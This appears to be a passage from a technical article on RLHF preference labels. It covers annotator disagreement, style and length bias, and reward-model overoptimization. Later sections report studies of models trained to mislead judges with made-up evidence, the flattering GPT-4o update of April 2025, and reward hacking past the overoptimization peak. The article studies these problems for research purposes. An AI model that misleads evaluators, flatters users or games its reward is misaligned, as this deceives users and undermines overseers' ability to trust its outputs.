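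These gains are real, but the detector is still weak. If the scores of contested and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.615 would catch only a third of contested pairs at a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of agreed ones. In MultiPref, about half of the flagged pairs would be contested, compared with 39% if the developer picked pairs at random. The detector can help the developer decide where to buy extra labels, but it can't replace those labels.

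The HelpSteer2 model did better at finding prompts that divide people in general. The team used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. For 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and for 8 the task was unclear. The same count for ordinary prompts would show how much more common these cases are among the prompts ranked most divisive.

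### Twenty-five labels on one pair

Four labels give only a rough estimate of how people divide over a pair. If people are evenly split, all four labels will still match one time in eight. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent labels for each of 500 pairs, plus 25 ratings for each of 750 single responses. The responses answered 50 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. With 25 labels, an even split among people would produce a result at least as lopsided as 18 to 7 only about 4% of the time.

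The annotators often disagreed, as expected on such requests, but the pattern of disagreement varied widely between pairs. For some pairs, the labels spread almost evenly from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, while for others they clustered. Spreading the same 12,500 labels over 12,500 pairs would have covered far more comparisons and probably trained a better general reward model, but it could not have shown whether annotators were nearly indifferent between the two responses in a particular pair or strongly divided over them.

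Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from reward models and AI judges. They found a lower correlation for responses of similar quality and for those that people disagreed about, and concluded that current models handle such cases badly. But part of the drop occurs because correlation falls when responses vary less in quality, even if the model's errors stay the same size. If a reward model's errors are as large as the spread in true quality, the correlation is 0.71. With the same errors and half the spread, it is 0.45. Comparing the size of the errors would be a fairer test.

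Even with 25 labels on one comparison, a 13 to 12 split could mean that people are guessing or that they firmly disagree. Firm disagreement is more likely if most of the 25 say "strongly prefer", but you would have to ask the same people again to be sure.

Asking people about each response separately can also help interpret a split. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 people in Malaysia judged whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three responses and three judges per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would have discarded at least one that most judges accepted.

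The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct points of view than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each acceptance were an independent 65% chance, two or more responses would be accepted by a majority of participants on about 80% of prompts. The result still shows that people often find several answers good enough, which a forced choice hides. Asking annotators "Is the other response also acceptable?" on a sample of contested pairs would show whether they are rejecting a bad answer or choosing between two good ones.

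### Error or information?

Researchers disagree about what to do with minority labels. Many statistical methods assume that each item has one right label and that annotators who depart from the consensus are making mistakes. These methods estimate each annotator's reliability and give less weight to unreliable annotators. The assumption suits questions of fact. It can also be practical for other questions, since hired annotators work fast and can make mistakes, and a company that ships one model to everyone has to choose one way of answering.

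*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues the opposite and rejects even the word "disagreement", because it implies that two views cannot both hold. The paper assumes that annotators usually give their best judgement and that labels vary because items are ambiguous, people differ or several answers are right. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) applies this to reward models. If 60% of annotators want directness and 40% want careful caveats, a model trained on pooled labels will learn to be direct and will suit 40% of users badly. It will suit someone even less if they are in the minority on length, formality and detail at once.

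The two views make different predictions:

| Test | If disagreement is error | If people really differ |
|---|---|---|
| Compare self-agreement with agreement | About equal | Self-agreement clearly higher |
| Split each annotator's labels in half | Dissent in one half does not predict dissent in the other | It does |
| Give annotators more time and a way to check facts | Splits shrink | Splits remain |
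| Tell the reward model who is judging | No gain | Better predictions, perhaps above the accuracy ceiling |
| Remove minority labels from training | Better predictions for everyone | Worse predictions for the minority |

If annotators consistently misread the task, the result would look like a real difference in preference in most of these tests, so the experiment with a definition should accompany them.

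The model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group of annotators has its own right label for each item, and that each person gives the group's label with some probability and otherwise answers carelessly. In simulations where a fifth of the annotators belonged to a minority group, its estimates of individual reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes one right label for everyone. A developer who assumes one right label could therefore mistake reliable minority annotators for careless ones.

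Results on real labels were mixed. The researchers grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, labels cleaned with their model predicted new annotators' answers in each group better than pooled or raw labels did. For offensiveness, cleaning made no significant difference. The offensiveness labels weren't necessarily full of errors, since people can have stable tastes that don't follow demographic lines. When the researchers read the items, they found many that depended on personal judgement, such as an encouraging remark with a swear word in it.

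The evidence so far suggests that both sides are partly right, to an extent that depends on the task. In their retests, Abercrombie and colleagues attributed about a quarter of disagreement to stable differences, but they studied classification tasks rather than preferences. The personalised reward model that kept improving on PRISM also suggests that some differences are real. The three-day retest of ChatGPT users doesn't allow a comparison between people, because each person judged only answers to their own questions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the most widely used preference datasets.

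A developer could settle the matter for a particular project by having four people each label 300 pairs twice. That takes 2,400 labels, or $1,200 at 50 cents each. Researchers could also run the split-half test on existing data, since MultiPref's 189 annotators labelled about 225 pairs each.

### Deciding what to buy next

No single pair will have enough labels to show why raters disagree, and an average over the whole dataset can hide different causes. A developer should calculate the two rates separately for each kind of prompt, because raters may disagree about poems because of taste and about programming questions because of mistakes.

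**Mistakes.** Extra votes correct random slips but not errors that annotators can't see. In one pair that Zhang and colleagues classed as an error, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One response named Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the sieve of Eratosthenes, neither of which finds a generator on its own. A mathematician's label on that pair is more useful than ten ordinary ones, and a corrected third response would be more useful still.

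In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues separate mistakes from valid differences by asking annotators to explain their labels and then, in a second round, to judge whether the explanations are valid. They define an error as a label given for an invalid reason. The method works best when reasons can be checked, as when annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. It is riskier for preferences, because Wu's participants readily justified choices they had not made.

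**Taste.** If the target is what people in general want, labels from new people add much more information than repeat labels from the same person. When annotators agree with themselves 80% of the time and with each other 62% of the time, the variance of a single label is about 0.19 on average. Differences between annotators account for 0.09 of that, and repeats can remove only the other 0.10. Any number of repeats from one annotator on a pair therefore gives no more information about the population than labels from about two different people. When the two rates are 67% and 66%, five repeats from one person are nearly as informative as one label from each of five people.

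Small groups need even more labels. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, five labels per item recovered a group's views with 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of annotators. For a group of 10%, even 15 labels per item did not reach that accuracy, because a random draw of 15 people has a one-in-five chance of including nobody from the group. Recruiting directly from the group is cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone.

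If the product can adapt to individuals, the developer should measure stable taste and collect many varied pairs from each person. Gârbacea would keep safety rules the same for all users, so disagreements over refusals would remain a matter of policy. A setting for answer length might deal with the most common cause of disagreement in the table of ten without a personalised reward model.

Grading annotators on how often they match an expert penalises anyone whose taste differs from the expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that grading them on how often they match their own earlier labels often identifies careful work better, especially where preferences split close to evenly and matching the expert is largely luck. But if pay depends on consistency, annotators have a reason to adopt a simple rule such as always choosing the longer response.

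**Unclear tasks.** When a task is unclear, the developer should stop buying labels until someone has rewritten the question. *Hidden Consensus* uses the question "When did Malaysia become independent?" to show that two answers can both be acceptable. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963. A thousand labels would show which date is more popular with annotators, but the developer needs to decide whether the model should pick one reading, explain both or ask what the user means. The developer can then instruct annotators to reward that behaviour.

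Rewriting the instructions nearly always raises agreement, but the rise can be misleading. If the new guidelines say that shorter is better, annotators will agree more about length because they are following the guidelines, not necessarily because they prefer shorter responses. A model trained on their labels can then overdo what the guidelines reward, as InstructGPT did with hedging. Before collecting another large batch of labels, the developer should ask a few people who haven't seen the guidelines whether they like the responses that the new labels favour.

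## Checking whether labels follow style or persuasion instead of quality

Repeated questions and agreement rates can't expose a bias that nearly every annotator shares, such as a preference for longer or more confident responses. A developer can look for such a bias by measuring how well a few surface features predict the labels, and by having annotators compare a correct response with an incorrect one.

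### Predicting labels from style

The usual style test comes from *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang. They wanted to know how much of a model's ranking on the site came from its presentation, so they counted each answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words) and its headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, they divided the difference between two answers by the total:

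$$z = \frac{n_A - n_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

The gap between 20 and 40 tokens then counts for much more (0.33) than the gap between 500 and 520 (0.02). To test a reward model in the same way, as *WorldPM* does, the developer fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the score gap and the four style differences:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(r_A - r_B) + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3 + \beta_4 z_4\big)$$

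The developer fits this model three times on half of the held-out labels, once with the style differences alone, once with the score gap alone, and once with both. The developer then computes the log loss of each version on the other half.

Suppose the better response is also the longer one in half of all pairs. In one dataset, the labels depend mainly on quality, and annotators choose the better response 88% of the time when it is longer and 73% when it is shorter. In another, the labels depend mainly on length, and annotators choose the longer response 88% of the time when it is better and 73% when it is worse. A reward model that learned either pattern perfectly would correctly predict 81% of individual labels.

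| Loss in bits per label | Quality drives the labels | Length drives the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Length alone | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Reward score alone | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Knowing which response is longer provides 92% of the reward model's improvement over guessing when length drives the labels, and 5% when quality does. Accuracy and loss don't show this difference between the two reward models.

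Adding length to the score makes no difference in this example because the reward model has already learned the annotators' habits. If adding style features lowers the loss, style affects the labels differently from how it affects the reward model's scores. A positive coefficient for length means annotators favour length more than the reward model's scores reflect.

The developer should also check whether the reward model's predictions correlate with style more strongly than the labels do. If the responses appear in random order and annotators pick the longer one 60% of the time, the correlation between label and length is $2 \times 0.6 - 1 = 0.2$. If the reward model scores the longer one higher 70% of the time, the correlation between its predictions and length is 0.4, so it seems to exaggerate the annotators' preference for longer responses.

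Label noise can create the same gap, because randomly flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels shrinks this correlation, and any other preference in the labels, to $1-2e$ of its true size. At a 16% flip rate, a true correlation of 0.4 appears as 0.27. Dividing the labels' correlation by $1-2e$ makes the comparison fairer.

On Chatbot Arena, length mattered far more than formatting. Controlling for both moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. But Li and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis can't prove that style caused the votes. An answer that works through a problem step by step may be longer and more accurate, so the coefficient for length partly reflects the value of the reasoning.

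### Recognising the writer

Counting headings and bold text misses much of what makes a model's writing recognisable. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people choose the better of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in a video. A regression that used only the length of the descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them scored 65.8 on a measure similar to accuracy, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the text, images and sound scored 66.8. Using only the names, the regression scored 65.5, and using only length, it scored 56.1.

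Controlling for length made little difference. On 310 pairs of similar length, the regression scored 64.4 and the trained models about 65. A simple classifier correctly identified which of seven models wrote a description 99.5% of the time, based on its wording, so a reward model that isn't given the models' names can still learn which one wrote each description.

The audit shows that a reward model can reach the usual scores on this dataset without checking either description against the video. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that people chose by style. Some models may describe emotions better, in which case their record of wins is good evidence of quality.

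When a label favored the writer with the weaker record, the trained models still preferred the writer with the stronger record 63–80% of the time. This is less evidence against the models than it seems, because only one annotator judged each pair and surprising labels are more likely than others to be mistakes.

Developers can add the name of the model that wrote each response to their own style regression. If the name provides most of the predictive power, the next batch should include pairs in which the same model wrote both responses, so that the name can't predict which one is preferred.

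### Rewriting pairs to match in style

To find out whether style causes the choice, the developer has to change the style, keep the content and ask people again. The developer can start with 400 labelled pairs whose responses differ greatly in length or format. A language model rewrites both responses to a similar length and layout, and a person checks that the facts haven't changed. New annotators label the rewritten pairs, while others relabel the originals, because some labels would change even without the rewriting.

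Suppose the response that was originally longer wins 65% of the original pairs but only 52% of the rewritten ones. The 13-point drop is nearly four times its standard error, which suggests that most of the advantage came from style. If the response instead still wins about 65% of the rewritten pairs, its content was probably better.

Rewriting can have side effects. A model that adds bullet points to a response may also correct a typo or spoil a joke. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice, once to add the feature and once to remove it. It then compares the two rewritten versions, which should share most of the side effects.

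In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this technique to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On average, the features' correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. Random label noise can't explain the opposite signs, because it can shrink a correlation but not reverse it.

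Conflict rates varied widely around the average. Reward models and people disagreed on about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, but on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. In the data used to train these reward models, annotators chose the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one response had it. Jargon may often come with expertise, so sensible labels could have taught the models to reward jargon itself.

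More labels on ordinary pairs might not correct that, but pairs designed to separate a feature from quality can help. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated response was always labeled as worse. The models' rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their performance on RewardBench held up. But the exaggerations could be crude. One flattering response expressed amazement at how "perfectly exercise aligns with optimal health outcomes", and people who reject that may still appreciate a milder compliment.

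### Fifteen million forum votes

*WorldPM* tests how far style can explain a flat learning curve. Researchers from Alibaba and Fudan University trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on roughly 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, using each pair once, and tracked the models' loss on 12 outside test sets. The preferred answer in each pair was the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker had accepted it).

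| Type of test | What decides the right choice | Loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | One response contains an error, misses the point or is incomplete | Fell for every model size |
| Known answers | Checks of code, mathematics, factual knowledge and instruction-following | Fell on all tests for the largest model, on two for the 7-billion model and on none for the smallest |
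| Subjective | Votes on Chatbot Arena, expert labels from HelpSteer2, or GPT-4's choices | Soon levelled off or rose for every model size |

The models learned something general from the forum votes. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only on the mathematics forum predicted Chatbot Arena votes as well as one trained on all the forums (62.9% and 62.8%).

The researchers suspect that style limited improvement in the subjective results. Early in training, the model correctly predicted 82% of the forum votes when the chosen answer was longer but only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy on votes for longer answers barely changed afterwards, while accuracy on votes for shorter answers rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model's predictions also became less correlated with length and formatting. If Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 reward style more than the trained model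 does, the model can improve in other ways without predicting their choices any better.

A model's early preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a fault. Longer answers on StackExchange get slightly more votes, so length is a useful clue when the model can't yet judge the content. But overall accuracy then doesn't show whether the model has learned anything besides length. A developer should plot accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response is longer and those in which it is shorter. If the second curve is still rising while the first holds steady, the model is still learning more from the labels than a preference for length.

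The style regression supports part of the researchers' account. Controlling for style changed the loss considerably on Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's choices, and the effect grew with training. It also revealed an advantage for the largest model over the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's choices. It changed the loss very little on HelpSteer2's expert labels, which came from several annotators following guidelines.

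Even after controlling for style, more training data didn't improve results on the subjective tests, which the researchers call an open question. The expert labels are especially puzzling because style hardly affected them, yet results on them didn't improve with more data either. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, since the regression rescales the scores. The researchers suspect that forum voters and annotators differ in ways the style features don't measure. Noise in the test labels may also have hidden some improvement.

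Training on the forum votes taught the largest model something useful, even though the curves were flat. After fine-tuning on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, the model correctly predicted 66.7% of Chatbot Arena votes with style control, compared with 64.8% when it had not first trained on the forum votes.

The apparent stopping point also depended on the judge. The team had the largest reward model pick the best of 256 responses to a prompt, and AI judges scored its picks. Results peaked after 600,000 training pairs on AlpacaEval, whose instructions ask only for the best output from a human perspective, but kept improving up to 10 million pairs on Arena-Hard, whose instructions ask for concise answers. A developer using only AlpacaEval might have stopped at 6% of the data that was still improving results on Arena-Hard.

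Some Chatbot Arena votes were wrong. One user asked whether $a+c$ must divide $b+d$ whenever $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. One answer gave a correct counterexample, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The other gave a confident "proof" that the claim is true, and the voter preferred it. The wrong answer was also shorter, so correcting for a bias towards length would not have caught the mistake.

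### Testing annotators on known answers

Developers can catch such errors by mixing a few hundred test pairs into the ordinary work, each with one right response and one wrong one. The pairs could come from mathematics problems with known answers, from programs that the developer can run, or from correct responses paired with copies that have a mistake added. Annotators should have their usual time and tools, and they shouldn't know which pairs are tests.

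On questions with a known correct answer, the fraction of labels that favor the wrong response directly estimates the flip rate. If it is well above the flip rate implied by the annotators' agreement on the same pairs, the annotators probably share a bias.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) tested crowdworkers, experts and AI judges with deliberately flawed answers. They found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

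Test pairs can have shortcuts too. *WorldPM* dropped one model's answers from a programming test because the correct answer was usually the shorter one (correlation −0.62). If long and short answers were equally likely to appear first, always choosing the shorter would be right about 81% of the time. To remove this shortcut, the correct answer should be the longer one in about half of the test pairs.

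The developer should repeat the test as the model improves, using a fixed set of pairs and a fresh set that pairs the current model's correct responses with its wrong ones. Suppose annotators choose the wrong response in 15% of both sets at first. Three batches later, the rate is still 15% on the fixed set but 25% on the fresh one. With 300 fresh pairs each time, the rise is about three times its standard error. The annotators seem as careful as before, but a label on a fresh pair now carries about 0.19 bits instead of 0.39.

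This doesn't necessarily mean the model is learning to deceive. As it improves, it may stop making obvious mistakes, so only the subtle ones remain. To rule out this explanation, the developer can compare the old and new models on questions that both get wrong.

The same approach works for flattery. Annotators can be shown prompts in which the user states a false belief, and choose between a response that agrees and one that corrects the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest also testing the reward model, by generating many responses to such prompts and comparing the average score of those that agree with the average score of those that correct the user. They show mathematically that if agreement scores higher on average, even light training against the reward model will make the language model agree more. In their experiments, agreement often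 did score higher.

### Did RLHF teach models to mislead?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human judges on answers a model gave before and after reinforcement learning. The judges had three minutes to assess an answer about a long story, along with the model's argument for it, or ten minutes to assess a program. For the story questions, the reward came from either a reward model built for the task or a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

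The last two columns show how often judges accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

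Correctness barely improved, and the judges put at least as much effort into the new answers as the old ones. The trained story model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test the judges wrote.

Flaws in the experiment probably explain much of this result. The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the code had cut most stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the stories, so they could reward answers that sounded right but couldn't check whether they were correct.

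The critics then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had shown no gain. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that cutting long inputs short is common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Many annotators do work like that, but the original paper presented its setup as standard RLHF and mentioned neither restriction.

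The critics reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in programming, where the code had cut about a third of the prompts. The judges did accept more wrong answers, but the study is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. In the corrected experiment, a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes helped the language model become more accurate once the reward model received the story. Before deciding that further labels are useless, a developer should check that annotators and the reward model both have the information they need to judge a response.

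### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, shows how approval can mislead a developer in a released product. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

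Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the positive results from users. A trial that measures approval can't independently check a reward that also measures approval. Testing the model on prompts in which users state mistaken beliefs might have revealed the sycophancy.

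The episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because users may give it for a correct answer or a pleasant one. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

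### When style is part of what people want

Some preferences for style are legitimate. Someone following a recipe may want numbered steps, and labels that favour them are then good evidence of what that person wants. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". So a strong effect of style in a regression doesn't necessarily mean that the labels are biased.

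A preference for a style is part of what people want if they would keep it after understanding its benefits and drawbacks. Someone who picks a longer answer because it seems more thorough might change their mind on learning that it contains nothing extra. To test this, the developer can show people a long and a short version of a response with the same content, tell half of them that the content is the same, and compare the two groups' choices. If the longer version wins 65% of the time among people who weren't told but only 50% among those who were, the people who weren't told probably took length as a sign of better content. If it wins 65% in both groups, people seem to like the length itself.

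People may also change their minds after using a response, so a test could have them cook from the recipe or answer questions about an explanation before choosing between the two versions. These tests should include the product's users, because annotators paid to read quickly may value headings more than users do.

Developers can also ask annotators about content and style separately. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) asked annotators which response answered the request better and which came closer to a given writer's style. Agreement was 0.779 on content and lower on style. Matching a writer's style is different from having an appealing style, but a developer could use the same format to ask which style is better. When annotators say one response has better content and the other has better style, their overall choice shows which they value more.

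Style shouldn't decide every pair, even when annotators genuinely like it. Someone may prefer lists when both responses are correct but still not want a neat list of wrong instructions. Researchers can measure how often style overrides correctness by using pairs in which one response is known to be wrong, and making that response plain in half the pairs and polished in the other half. If annotators choose the wrong response 10% of the time when it is plain and 30% when it is polished, format is overriding correctness, which few people would endorse on reflection.

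If people want a certain style, removing its influence from the reward model can make the model worse. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model whose main score could not follow length or the writer's record, and its performance fell close to chance. They acknowledge that the correction may also have removed real signs of quality. Once the reward model has learned a style that people want, further labels confirming it are redundant. If people don't want the style, the next labels should come from pairs that separate it from content.

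## What happens when a model is optimized against the labels

A reward model that predicts held-out labels well can still be a bad target for training. Those labels cover only the kinds of response that annotators saw. Training pushes the language model toward whatever responses score highest, including ones unlike anything in the labelled data, so it can find the reward model's mistakes even when they are rare. The last check is therefore to optimize a language model against the reward model, first a little and then a lot, and judge the results by a separate standard.

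The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n selection, in which the language model generates $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose the reward model scores one response in 1,000 far too high. That lowers accuracy on held-out pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. But a pool of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated response, and when it does, the reward model picks one.

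The same thing happened with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The OpenAI team optimized language models more and more strongly against an early reward model, and annotators compared the resulting summaries with ones written by Reddit users. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

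A later reward model from the same project was almost as accurate as a single human, but it undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it, a flaw that training could exploit. People preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the true standard for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Higher accuracy tended to help, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different language models. Expected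 calibration error, which helps to detect noisy labels, barely predicted the results (rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.06).

One possible reason is that test pairs don't resemble what the model writes during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this argument about public benchmarks. Wen and colleagues tried testing on responses from the model about to be trained, but the correlation rose only slightly for reinforcement learning (to 0.65) and fell for best-of-n (to 0.64). This doesn't refute the argument, because those responses came from the model before training, and the problem arises once training has changed it.

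The quality of the test responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For reinforcement learning, the most predictive pairs contained a top response and a middling one. A test set made up mostly of good responses paired with bad ones therefore leaves out the comparisons that matter most late in training.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges because asking people to judge every stage of training is expensive. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on InstructGPT's human labels. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold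 model. As optimization continued, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-n selection it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 at $n=16$ and 5.9 at $n=1{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed

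$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly errors overtake it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

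A small change in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold gain peaks at 1.25, when the reward model picks from about 1,400 responses. If better labels cut $\beta$ to 0.16, the peak rises to 1.56 and moves to about 47,000 responses.

One of the team's examples shows what happens past the peak. The prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A small proxy chose "A sponge" from ten responses, but from 100 it chose a sentence about the swirling air of a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

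A reward model needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while training once on 8,000 raised it substantially. But Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data, so we can't use their curves to predict how much the next batch will add.

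### How much of the gain is real

The simplest explanation for part of the gap is that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random noise. Call the gold reward $X$ and the noise $Z$, and suppose they are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The proxy reward is $X + Z$. If a response has a proxy reward of $c$, its expected gold reward is some share $k$ of $c$. The right $k$ leaves an error, $X - k(X+Z)$, that is uncorrelated with the proxy:

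$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(X - k(X+Z),\; X+Z\big) = \mathrm{Var}(X) - k\big[\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)\big] = 0$$

For normal variables, being uncorrelated means being independent, so no other information in the proxy score can improve the estimate. Solving for $k$ gives

$$\text{gold gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the gold reward has a variance of 1, two thirds of the proxy gain is real when the noise variance is 0.5, and 80% is real when it is 0.25.

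The loss compared with a perfect reward model is smaller than these shares suggest, because noise also inflates the proxy gain. When a reward model picks the best of 16 responses with a noise variance of 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 2.16 and the gold reward by 1.44. A perfect reward model would have raised the gold reward by 1.77. Halving the noise variance increases the gold gain by about 10%, to 1.58.

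If all the noise came from annotators' random slips, doubling the number of labels would roughly halve its variance, but only independent errors average out. Suppose that, besides the noise variance of 0.5, the proxy has an error of variance 0.25 that every annotator shares, such as a liking for length or flattery. At first, 57% of the proxy gain is real. Doubling the labels raises this to 67%, and no number of labels can raise it above 80%.

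If a reward model differed from the gold standard only by random noise, its accuracy would determine how much of the gain in proxy reward carried over to the gold reward. The share would be two thirds for a model that agrees with the gold standard on 80% of pairs, and 80% for one that agrees on 85%. Wen and colleagues found reward models that did not fit this relation. With noise alone, the gold reward would also never fall as the proxy reward rose, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the training data. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the labelled pairs, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

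### What more comparisons can buy

The missing formula for the amount of data came from Aouad and colleagues, whose learning curve for reward models appeared earlier. Their theory covers both the number of comparisons $M$ and the divergence budget $K$, the furthest that the optimized model may drift from the original. The achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

When $K$ is small, the language model hasn't changed enough to use all the information in the labels. Once $K$ is large, it has used all of that information, so further optimization can't add any real gain.

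The proof of the upper limit has two parts. It assumes that gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A model that chooses responses independently of their rewards gets an average reward of $\mu$, and $\Delta$ is the gain over $\mu$.

**The budget.** By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity $f$ under the new model is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the original. Taking $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response, gives

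$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive $t$. Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best value, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

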